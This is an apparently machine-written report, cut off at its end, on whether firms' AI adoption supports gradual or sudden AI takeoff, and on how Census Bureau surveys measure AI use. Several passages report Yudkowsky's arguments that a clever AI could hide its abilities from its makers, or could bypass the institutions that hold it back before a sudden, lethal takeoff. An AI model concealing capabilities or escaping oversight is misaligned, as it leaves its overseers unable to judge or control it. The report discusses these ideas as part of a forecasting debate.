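# Business adoption of AI as evidence about how hard AI is to deploy

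## The gradualist forecast and the friction forecast

Business adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) is the process by which firms start using AI in their work. It ranges from a clerk asking a chatbot to tidy up an email to a bank handing a whole class of tasks to software agents. Efforts to measure it multiplied after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 introduced the general public to generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content. Since 2023, statistical agencies have asked firms whether they use AI, researchers have asked workers similar questions, and analysts have tallied what companies spend on AI.

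Economists use these figures to study how AI affects productivity and jobs, but the figures also bear on an argument among people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued that AI would transform the economy before its most powerful forms arrived. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, answered that regulation, bureaucracy and reluctance would prevent that early transformation. This report calls Christiano's position the gradualist forecast and Yudkowsky's the friction forecast. Both men made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed, so neither could have adjusted his to fit the adoption record.

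### AGI, takeoff and the years before

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. Much of the worry about it concerns a feedback loop in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the loop in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Suppose a coding assistant does 1 percent of the work of building the next AI model. A better assistant might do 5 percent, and a later one 50 percent. An AGI could by definition do all of it, faster than people and in millions of cheap copies. This loop is a large part of why some people think takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability or economic effect, could be short.

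AI's capabilities can grow faster than its economic effect, though. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He gave about even odds that this would take less than three years, supposing AGI comes by 2100. His forecast is about what AI could automate, whether or not businesses have deployed it. For example, an AI that could do an insurer's paperwork adds nothing to output while the insurer's lawyers are still reviewing the contract.

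Deployment friction is anything other than the AI's own limits that delays its productive use, such as rules, approvals, old software, habits, training and reorganisation. How much it matters is disputed, and a review of forecasting research, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), calls this dispute the "diffusion crux". Some people expect approvals, liability worries, organisational change and missing infrastructure to slow adoption however capable AI becomes. Others expect very capable systems to adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and remove obstacles to their own use.

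People who fear AGI care about its earlier economic effects mostly because those effects could serve as a warning. Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, explains how much warning each forecast allows. If takeoff is slow, everyone can see that something enormous is happening before it becomes dangerous. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to act, although the outcome then depends on companies and states behaving in their usual disorganized way. If takeoff is fast, the conventional view may still be that transformative AI is thirty years away on the day it arrives. Researchers would have to work out how to make it safe in advance, without trial and error, and whoever built the first such system might control everything that followed. Someone who expects a slow takeoff should therefore put more effort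 into steering governments and companies, and someone who expects a fast one should put more into getting the technical details right ahead of time.

Christiano used "slow takeoff" to mean that AI has large effects sooner, because weaker systems already matter, though the term sounds like the view that AI matters less. Yudkowsky objected that the effects come sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but not necessarily sooner on the calendar, since people who believe in slow takeoff often expect superintelligence later. The term "gradualist" avoids some of this confusion.

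### Christiano's argument

Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* starts from the observation that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first. So before anyone builds an extraordinarily intelligent AI, someone will probably have built one that is slightly less intelligent.

Christiano's argument depends mostly on his next claim, that this slightly worse AI would have nearly as large an effect as the better one on both economic growth and military power. If so, weaker systems will radically change the world before the strongest AI exists.

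Christiano supported this view with the track record of technology, where he thought the pattern held well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also argued that investors would have a financial reason to build less powerful systems first. If a group can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would presumably have bought an AI capable only of transforming the economy. Its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months, so somebody would have built it. This argument depends on the unstated assumption that customers can put the new system to use within those six months. If nobody is allowed to sell the AI, or buyers need five years to install it, it earns no such profits, and investors have less reason to build it early.

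Christiano stated the forecast in terms of world output so that it could be checked. Output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. As Alexander notes, world output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a four-year doubling, or growth of about 19 percent a year, would be far faster than any growth in living memory.

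The test concerns the order of two events, and it can be settled only after the faster one has happened. If output keeps doubling every 25 years, the test remains unresolved. Christiano was not certain that his forecast would pass, and told Alexander that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one third.

In conversation with Yudkowsky three years later, Christiano described the run-up in more detail. He expected the value of AI to climb gradually in many industries while investment rose fast. There would be "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and they would speed up programming a great deal before the end. He suggested that annual revenue from Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model, would start below $10 million and double each year.

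His forecast did not, however, require every firm to adopt AI. He estimated that Google already made up about 1 percent of the US economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers might make up 10 to 20 percent, so a fairly small number of very large companies could transform output with AI. He added that he expected much wider adoption than Yudkowsky did. If surveys showed that a low share of firms used AI, that would count against the gradualist forecast, but it would not refute it if those firms had grown enormous.

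### Yudkowsky's reply

On September 14, 2021, Yudkowsky commented on the essay in a Discord server and then argued with Christiano there. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a retrospective on the debate, describes the two sides as "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff".

He granted the opening premise that an invention nearly always has some earlier, worse version if one looks hard enough. But he rejected the inference that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology should have even 10 percent of the effect. No cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have got nowhere near a tenth of the way to the Moon.

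Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimps for science or toolmaking, so a small change could release a large unused potential. AI developers, he said, work hard on usefulness and will pick up such gains as they go. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that such jumps are possible, and that nothing guarantees AI developers will find useful halfway points first.

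The chimpanzee argument concerns the link from technology to ability, while deployment friction concerns the link from ability to effects on the world. Yudkowsky thought both links could break. He also expected a sufficiently clever AI to hide its abilities from its makers, and a self-improving AI to pull ahead abruptly. Alexander counts regulation among the "contingent" disagreements and treats the nature of AI progress as the fundamental one. Evidence about business adoption therefore bears on only part of Yudkowsky's position. If firms adopted AI without friction, he would be wrong about the second link but could still be right that AGI will arrive with a jump.

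### The exchange on deployment lag

Christiano's essay had anticipated the objection that the economy will jump when superintelligence arrives, because today's AI takes a long time to deploy and a superintelligence could deploy itself almost at once. He replied, as he did throughout his argument, that there will be intermediate stages. Some AI will be faster to deploy than today's but slower than a superintelligence. He expected the lag to shrink as systems improve, with the economic effect building up along the way.

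Yudkowsky thought this was wrong about the source of the lag. He attributed much of it to "adoption lag and regulatory lag and bureaucratic sclerosis across companies and countries", which somewhat smarter AI would do little to reduce. He said people could already double world output by opening borders and building houses, but both are largely illegal, and it would also be illegal for AIs to build the houses.

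His other examples work the same way. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour would save almost no time. Flawless machine translation might arrive well before AGI, but most barriers to trade and migration have nothing to do with language. The best-known example is self-driving cars. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy one, because only the car needs government approval.

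In Yudkowsky's picture, friction can lead to a sudden end because the lag stays roughly where it is until some AI becomes powerful enough to bypass the institutions that cause it. Until then, world output keeps to its trend. He called it one of those things that "wants to stay on a track". His main expectation was steady growth of about 5 percent a year, after which everyone dies within seconds.

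Suppose an AI able to run a customer service department arrives six years before AGI. If firms need two years to put it to work, the economy benefits from it for four years before AGI. If they need eight, the economy gets no benefit before AGI, and the output statistics show nothing unusual until AGI arrives. The two forecasts can therefore agree on every technical milestone and still disagree completely about what happens to the economy. For the same reason, a given amount of friction supports Yudkowsky's case more if AGI is close than if it is decades away.

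When pressed on where growth could come from, Christiano named factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He granted that some governments would not allow these to be built, but thought it unlikely that all of them would refuse. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He said that the costs of aircraft and medical technology are mainly regulatory and that rich countries consistently make the same regulatory mistakes. He gave as an example that they all refuse to open their borders.

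Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. By his reasoning, enough friction in deploying AI for AI research would help cause the sudden jump that he thought unlikely.

Yudkowsky left room for a good deal of adoption. If the world lasted until 2035, he could imagine neural networks becoming as common as computers were in 1995 or 2005. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex took a massive leap within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it, or if it stagnated for five. If he had to bet on some AI product making a sudden leap in income, he would choose one in a lightly regulated field, such as coding tools or romantic chatbots. Under the friction forecast, then, firms may adopt AI, but their use of it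 will not add up to a transformed economy.

The two views were hard to bet on. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted crazy events at the end and ruled out nothing beforehand. They came closest to agreeing on a bet about whether world output would grow 10 percent in a year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to reach, but said that if AI had plainly caused it, he would treat it as the start of what Christiano had predicted. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could not win such a bet until doomsday. The friction forecast predicts years of ordinary growth, but Christiano would also expect them if AI were not good enough yet.

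### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a third view, that friction need not end in catastrophe. Their "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity and the internet. They reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

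Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the core of the argument five months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that gains in AI capability change society through a long chain of causes, and that both benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. They expect these effects to be slow and gradual even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so they told readers not to move towards their view because a new model had disappointed, or away from it because of a breakthrough.

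*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, sets out the chain's four stages. First, researchers invent new methods. Companies then turn the methods into products. Next, people, teams and firms choose to use the products, which is adoption in the narrow sense. Finally comes diffusion, when organisations change their processes and structures, and legislators change the law, to suit the new tools. Later stages depend on earlier ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each has its own speed limit. Individual habits change slowly but fairly predictably. Reforming a rigid institution is much less certain. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

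They also claim that AI seldom takes over the part of a job that was holding things up, because earlier software has already sped up much of the work that software can reach. The bottlenecks are often regulation or other constraints outside the firm. In some fields, such as law, rivals may use the productivity gain to outdo each other, with little benefit to anyone else.

Narayanan and Kapoor's slogan "deployment is not diffusion" warns against treating access to AI as evidence of its use. A company can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't show how many of them use it, for how long, or for what. By their account, almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models (ones that reason at length before they answer) to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor want to know the depth of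 use, meaning how much of a person's or firm's activity involves AI, rather than whether any of it does.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less evasive about timing than their critics sometimes suggest. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. When its team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. In slides based on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan asked how soon the transformative effects would unfold and answered "Over decades."

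Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Yudkowsky about what causes the delay but not about how it ends. Yudkowsky expects an AI that can get past the institutions in its way. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and hold that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so improving its design cannot remove them. They concede in a footnote in the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described the framework as correct "unless and until" some such discontinuity occurs. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will set the pace.

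Adoption figures can therefore help to distinguish Christiano's view, that the lag will shrink as AI improves, from the view that it will persist. But they can hardly distinguish Yudkowsky's view from Narayanan and Kapoor's, because their expectations for the years before AGI look much alike. Those two camps disagree about whether the AI at the end of the process can break out of it, and a survey of firms provides no evidence about that.

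### What each view implies for firms

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about world output, investment and revenue, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about mechanisms and timescales of decades. None of them predicted what percentage of firms would adopt AI, so a survey finding that 10 percent or 80 percent of firms use it would not directly confirm or refute any of the three views. In the table below, the last column stays close to what each of them wrote, and the columns on adoption, speed and depth are partly inferred from the arguments above.

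| View | Business adoption before AGI | Speed | Depth of use | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradualist forecast | Wide across industries, or very heavy in a few giant firms | Quickens as better AI takes less time to deploy | Deep enough to change what firms can produce | Doubles over four years before it first doubles in one |
| Friction forecast | Possibly common, above all in lightly regulated work such as programming | Held back by rules and institutions until an AI can bypass them | Too shallow in most of the economy to transform it | Stays on trend until a sudden end |
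| AI as normal technology | Broad in time, with access running far ahead of real use | Set by human and organisational change, over decades | Grows slowly as firms rework their processes | Changes gradually, with no sudden break |

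## How the US Census Bureau's business survey measures AI use

In October 2026 about a quarter of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. The figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a short questionnaire that the Bureau sends out every two weeks. Economists treat it as the main source on AI use by US firms, but its results are easy to misread. In September 2025 a chart of the data led several news outlets to report that large companies were using AI less. In November 2025 the measured rate nearly doubled because the Bureau changed a few words in the question.

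### From 1.2 million firms to one percentage

Every year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses from a population of roughly six million. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and sends the survey to one panel at a time. Each panel has two weeks to answer, so a firm receives the survey every twelve weeks, four or five times in all. The Bureau then does not survey those firms again for at least a year.

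The survey covers only businesses with employees, so it excludes freelancers with no staff. It also excludes farms, railways, religious organisations and government offices. Many Census surveys oversample large companies, but this one does not, according to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), the first study of its AI questions. Most US firms are small, so most firms in the sample are too. John Haltiwanger, an economist who advises the Bureau on tracking AI, said in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that 90 percent of US firms have fewer than 20 employees. The median firm has fewer than five.

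The survey is voluntary, and most firms don't respond. In a note for the Federal Reserve, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) counted about 20,000 responses per wave in the last four waves of 2025, or roughly one in ten of the firms surveyed. Firms could answer "yes", "no" or "do not know", and 10 to 11 percent of respondents chose "do not know".

The Bureau then weights the replies to make up for the firms that didn't reply. If small firms in Ohio reply less often than large ones, each small Ohio firm that does reply counts for more. The published rate is the total weight of the firms that said yes, divided by the total weight of all firms that answered the question. Firms that said "do not know" are included in the denominator, so they lower the rate as much as firms that said no.

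With 20,000 replies, chance alone can move a rate near 25 percent by roughly half a point either way, and probably a little more after weighting. Rates also vary because the survey rotates its panels, so consecutive waves question different firms. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied, includes a table of Census data in which the national rate fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between two waves in early 2026. The panel behind the lower figure had reported 17.3 percent twelve weeks earlier, so AI use among those firms had, if anything, risen slightly. It is safer to compare waves twelve weeks apart, or to average six consecutive waves so that every panel counts once.

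### Three versions of the question

From September 2023, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks, giving machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. It also asked whether they expected to use AI in the next six months. Bonney and colleagues argued that the first question picked up direct and significant uses of AI, but accepted that it could miss incidental ones. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* later gave drafting emails as an example of a use the question was not meant to cover.

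By this measure, 3.7 percent of firms used AI in September 2023 and 5.4 percent in February 2024. The rate had reached about 10 percent by autumn 2025, when a federal shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks.

When collection resumed on November 17, 2025, the Bureau asked instead whether a firm used AI "in any of its business functions", and 17.3 percent of firms said yes. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording, since firms could now count AI they used for marketing, administration or finance. European data make this plausible. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21 percent use it in production processes and 35 percent in marketing and sales.

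The jump also varied by industry in a way that fits this explanation. By Allen's figures, the rate in manufacturing rose from just under 5 percent to about 12 percent. The rate in professional services, which include law firms and consultancies, rose proportionally much less, from about 23 to 33 percent. A consultant who drafted a report with AI could presumably have said yes to the old question, because a consultancy's product is often a written report, while a factory that used AI only to write its advertisements could not have.

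Several early papers took the low rates under the first wording as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. But the rates were low largely because the question was narrow, so even in 2024 they were weak evidence that firms faced severe friction in deploying AI.

Even the broader question may substantially undercount AI use. Across Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied that ratio to the 7 percent that the BTOS recorded in early 2025 and got 34 percent, twice the share later recorded with the new wording. They suspect that the European survey's list of eight specific technologies helps respondents remember using AI, whereas the BTOS has one general question. Allen suggests that BTOS respondents may still think the question is about substantial use.

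*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports a third wording, in use from October 19, 2026, which asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The Bureau attributed the change to Executive Order 14434 of September 2026. The examples changed at the same time, from a list of technologies to data analysis, marketing, coding, customer service and pricing. The new examples could matter more than the new name, because an office manager who has never heard of natural language processing knows whether the firm uses a chatbot for its marketing.

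| When the Bureau collected answers | Key words of the question | First rate | Last or latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to early October 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% | about 10% |
| November 17, 2025 to October 18, 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| Since October 19, 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2% | 25.0% |

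The 24.6 percent figure refers to AI use between September 21 and October 4, 2026. Kent Applied dates each wave by the fortnight the question covers, while the Bureau's article dates it by when firms replied, two weeks later. After adjusting for this difference, both give a rate of 19.8 percent for the wave they both report, in spring 2026.

So far the Super Intelligence wording has had no obvious effect. The first panel to see it reported 24.2 percent, slightly below the previous wave but up from the 21.8 percent the same panel had reported twelve weeks earlier. The second panel rose from 22.4 to 25.0 percent. Both gains, about two and a half points in twelve weeks, are close to what the survey was already recording that summer. But two waves are too few to rule out a small effect in either direction.

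### Firm size and industry

Large firms use AI most, but use does not rise steadily with size. The table shows Willison's averages of the last six waves before the survey introduced the Super Intelligence wording.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI, six waves to October 4, 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
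| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms are slightly more likely to use AI than firms just above them in size. Bonney and colleagues found the same pattern in the survey's first months, when 5.5 percent of firms with one to four employees used AI, compared with 4.8 percent of those with 100 to 249 and 7.2 percent of the largest. Age may be part of the reason, because young firms tend to be small and are more likely to use AI. In the same months, 7.1 percent of the youngest firms used it, compared with 2.8 percent of the oldest.

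The national rate mostly describes very small firms because there are so many of them. A company with 50,000 employees and a bakery with three each count as one firm. The rate changes considerably when economists weight firms by employment.

Differences between industries are wider still. In spring 2026 the rate was 39.7 percent in the information sector, which includes software and media companies, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and around 14 percent in retail. Haltiwanger also listed restaurants, hotels, transport, warehousing and agricultural services as industries where few firms use AI. In the wave with a national rate of 24.6 percent, the rate in health care and social assistance was slightly higher, at 27.6 percent, but nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. The ranking has been fairly stable. In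 the winter of 2023–24, information already had the highest rate, at 18.1 percent, and construction and agriculture had the lowest, at 1.4 percent.

Differences in AI use by firm size and by industry compound each other. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes the relation between AI use and firm size as J-shaped. According to its abstract, use in the winter of 2025–26 reached 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, while the national rate was 18 percent. If a few giant companies transformed output, as in Christiano's scenario, the change would show up first among these firms and would barely affect the national rate.

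When a company operates in more than one sector, the Bureau counts it in the national rate but not in any sector's rate. For example, a firm that runs both warehouses and a software business counts toward neither industry's rate. Since such firms are often large, the published sector rates probably exclude some of the heaviest AI users.

### The Apollo chart

Apollo's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* consisted of one chart and a few lines of text. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, wrote about it in his newsletter on September 7, 2025. The chart plotted BTOS rates of AI use by firm size, averaged over six waves. The rate for the largest firms, those with 250 or more employees, rose to nearly 14 percent in early summer and then fell to about 12 percent. Slok wrote that the data were "starting to show a slowdown in AI adoption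 for large companies".

Some of the press went further. Wilkins, in *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies*, presented the dip as evidence of a major slowdown. Fortune (2025) called it a reversal after a steep climb and reported that large-firm adoption had started at 3.7 percent in September 2023, but that was the rate for firms of all sizes. The article's figures for small and medium firms, 5.5 and 4.8 percent, match those Bonney and colleagues had published for the winter of 2023–24. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* more cautiously called the decline small and perhaps temporary, but still took it as a sign of hesitation.

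The dip was measured from a small sample of firms. Firms with 250 or more employees supply about 2.2 percent of the answers by Allen's count, or about 440 firms per wave at late-2025 response rates. The margin of error for a rate of 13 percent is then about plus or minus two and a half points. Apollo's six-wave average reduces the margin to about one point, so chance is a possible but not especially good explanation for the fall.

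A change of sample may better explain the apparent decline. On July 14, 2025, partway through it, the Bureau replaced its sample of firms, so the six-wave averages for August mixed firms from the old and new samples. If the large firms in the new sample used AI slightly less than those in the old one, the measured rate would fall even if no company had stopped using AI. Nobody appears to have shown that this happened, but the timing alone should have made readers wary of the word "declining".

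In September 2025 the Bureau was still asking only about AI used in producing goods or services, so a company that moved its AI work from a production trial to its marketing department could have changed its answer from yes to no.

The shutdown and the new wording then ended the series, so there was no later reading of the original question to settle the matter. Under the broader question, Willison's six-wave average for the largest firms rose from around 30 percent in early 2026 to 40.7 percent by October. The new wording accounts for most of the jump from 12 to 30 percent, but not for the later rise to 40.7. Large firms may have pulled back a little in the summer of 2025, at least in production, but they were certainly not abandoning AI.

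### The two AI supplements

The Bureau has twice added a longer set of questions to learn what firms do with AI, which a yes or no answer doesn't show. Each set ran for a full twelve-week cycle and went to all six panels. The Bureau pooled the answers to get a much larger sample than any single wave provides.

The first supplement ran from December 4, 2023 to February 25, 2024 and had 13 questions. It asked about the previous six months instead of two weeks. The Bureau's testers had found that respondents were often unsure what counts as AI, so the supplement opened with a list of 17 applications to tick, plus "other". The list included overlapping terms such as "machine learning" and "deep learning", in case a firm recognised only one of them.

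Firms that ticked at least one item then answered five more questions. These covered whether AI did tasks that employees used to do, how many such tasks it did, whether it had changed the number of staff, whether it had replaced equipment or software, and what else the firm had needed to change. The supplement then repeated the questions for the coming six months. Firms that expected not to use AI chose from ten reasons, including cost, lack of skilled staff, privacy, regulation and the belief that AI did not apply to their business. About 164,500 businesses took part, a response rate of around 16 percent.

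The second supplement ran from November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau revised the questions to capture generative AI and a broad range of business functions, according to the *Non-Substantive Change Request* it filed with the final text. The supplement asked firms about 15 functions, including finance, human resources, customer service, and research and development. It also asked about training, changes to workflows and new technology, and again asked non-users why they did not use AI.

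The main new feature was a separate set of questions about workers. Haltiwanger said the designers wanted to know how employees used AI even where it was not part of the firm's formal process. Workers used AI in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. Some managers evidently know that their staff use chatbots but do not count this as the business using AI.

The questionnaire for this version, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), lists an expected completion time of about 20 minutes, compared with the nine minutes that the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) gives for an average respondent. About 117,000 businesses answered, or around 10 percent.

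The supplement's extra questions probably contributed little to the jump to 17.3 percent, although the supplement began in the same week as the new core question. When the panel that gave that figure answered again in February, after the supplement had ended, the rate was 17.5 percent.

### Who replies, about which fortnight, and what they know

Nine in ten firms do not reply to the survey, so the accuracy of the reported AI use rate depends on whether the firms that reply resemble those that don't. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement B* (2024), filed in June 2024, the Bureau still expected at least 30 percent of firms to respond.

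The survey's weights correct for differences in response by state, industry and size. The size correction uses only three bands, and the top band includes every firm with 20 or more employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but 2.2 percent of BTOS respondents, and the top band is too wide to fully correct for this. The effect on the national rate of AI use should be small because so few firms are that large.

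A more serious problem is that the weights cannot correct for differences in firms' interest in AI. Suppose that firms using AI are 1.5 times as likely to answer an online survey as other firms of the same size, state and industry, perhaps because they are more comfortable with digital tools. A reported rate of 25 percent would then correspond to a true rate of about 18 percent. If non-users were instead 1.5 times as likely to answer, perhaps because firms using AI are busier, the true rate would be about 33 percent. These ratios are invented, and no published figure shows whether the survey overstates or understates AI use. As long as the bias stays roughly constant, it distorts the estimated level of AI use much more than the direction of the trend.

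The two-week window mostly lowers the measured rate of AI use. An accountant who uses AI once a quarter will usually answer no, as will a company that bought licences last year but hasn't used them since. The window also usefully excludes lapsed trials. There may be many of these, since Bonney and colleagues found in the winter of 2023–24 that about one in seven current users did not expect to be using AI six months later. But a firm where one person tried a chatbot once in the two weeks can give the same yes as a firm that depends on AI.

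The person filling in the form may also not know whether the company uses AI. The Bureau writes to one contact per company, and some of the people in its tests worked in accounts or finance and were unfamiliar with the firm's technical plans. Others may use AI without realizing it because it is built into another supplier's software. The definition the Bureau originally linked to could instead lead firms to overreport AI use, since its examples of AI included "data analytics", which many firms did long before ChatGPT.

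The measured rate of AI use depends on how "do not know" answers are treated. At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of firms said they used AI and 10 to 11 percent did not know. Excluding the firms that did not know would raise the rate to about 20 percent, and counting them all as users would raise it to nearly 29 percent. These firms are unlikely to be a random selection. In the survey's first months, firms that did not know whether they used AI had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 for users and 19 for non-users. Those that did not know but expected to use it within six months averaged 150. The uncounted users are therefore probably concentrated in larger companies, where one office can easily be unaware of what another is doing.

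## Why surveys taken in the same months report 18, 41 and 78 percent

At the end of 2025, one US survey found that 18 percent of firms used AI, another that 41 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and a third that 78 percent of the workforce worked at firms that used AI. Allen reports all three figures in the Federal Reserve note of April 2026. People can therefore cite a respectable survey to argue either that friction is holding AI back or that AI has already spread through the economy. An earlier Fed review, which Allen cites, compared 16 surveys and found estimates for mid-2024 ranging from about 5 to 40 percent.

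The 18 percent comes from the BTOS. The 41 percent comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64 that has asked about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Between 5,000 and 6,000 people usually answer. The survey gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples of generative AI and asks, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the share saying yes had reached 45.2 percent by May 2026.

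The 78 percent comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which the Atlanta Fed sends to business executives every month. In November 2025 it included questions about AI and received 1,032 responses. Executives said which of seven listed technologies their firm used: autonomous vehicles, data processing with machine learning, image processing with machine learning, robotics, text generation with large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), visual content creation, and "other".

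With samples this large, chance could change the results by a few points at most. The rest of the gap must come from differences in what the surveys counted, how the questions were asked, and who was asked.

### Counting firms, workers and employers

In a hypothetical town with ten employers, nine are shops with ten staff each, and none of the shops uses AI. The tenth employer is an insurer with 910 staff, 400 of whom use a chatbot. Even if everyone answered accurately, a survey of firms would find that 10 percent of employers use AI, a survey of workers would find that 40 percent of workers use it, and a survey measuring the share of workers whose employer uses AI would find 91 percent.

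The BTOS counts firms, the RPS counts workers, and the SBU estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. That share includes the insurer's 510 employees who don't use the chatbot, so it should generally be higher than the share of workers who use AI themselves. Allen therefore treats the SBU figure as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work.

The mix of industries does not explain the gap between the BTOS and the RPS, because a similar gap appears inside each industry. In finance, about 30 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while 63 percent of workers used generative AI. In hotels and restaurants the figures were 8 and 21 percent.

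### A worked example of weighting

A survey of firms can also produce an employment-weighted rate if each firm is counted in proportion to its staff. The table below gives the figures for this calculation. The shares of firms and employment come from Allen's note, and the rates of AI use are Willison's averages of the six BTOS waves to October 4, 2026. The rate for the smallest group is a simple average of the four BTOS size classes below 50 employees.

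| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of US employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

To get the firm-weighted rate, multiply each group's rate by its share of firms and add up the results:

(0.95 × 22.6) + (0.026 × 27.9) + (0.015 × 33.5) + (0.009 × 40.7) ≈ 23 percent

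This is close to the published national rate, which averaged 23.3 percent over the same six waves in Kent Applied's table. For the employment-weighted rate, use the shares of employment instead:

(0.266 × 22.6) + (0.076 × 27.9) + (0.097 × 33.5) + (0.562 × 40.7) ≈ 34 percent

Both calculations use the same answers from firms, but the largest firms contribute less than half a percentage point to the first total and about 23 points to the second.

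The 34 percent is probably too low, because the calculation treats all firms with 250 or more employees as one group. Within that group, a company with 300 staff counts as much as one with 300,000, and the biggest companies use AI most. Bonney and colleagues, who had the Census Bureau's own data, found an employment-weighted rate of 32 percent for the winter of 2025–26. Only around 30 percent of firms in the largest size class used AI at that time, so no weighting of the class averages could have produced 32 percent, and the biggest companies must have raised the rate.

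The employment-weighted rate is usually better for judging the gradualist and friction forecasts, because total output depends much more on the companies that employ half the workforce than on several million small businesses.

But weighting explains only part of the 60-point difference between 18 and 78 percent, because it raised the Census figure by just 14 points. Even if every firm with 250 or more employees had answered yes to the Census Bureau, and smaller firms had answered as they did in October 2026, the employment-weighted rate would be only about 68 percent. Weighting matters even less within the SBU, where 69.4 percent of firms used AI before weighting.

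Allen suspects that the surveys disagree mainly because they sample differently and count different units. This is plausible for the gap between the BTOS and the RPS, where weighting accounts for 14 of the 23 points, but much less so for the gap between the BTOS and the SBU, most of which remains after weighting.

### Which technologies count

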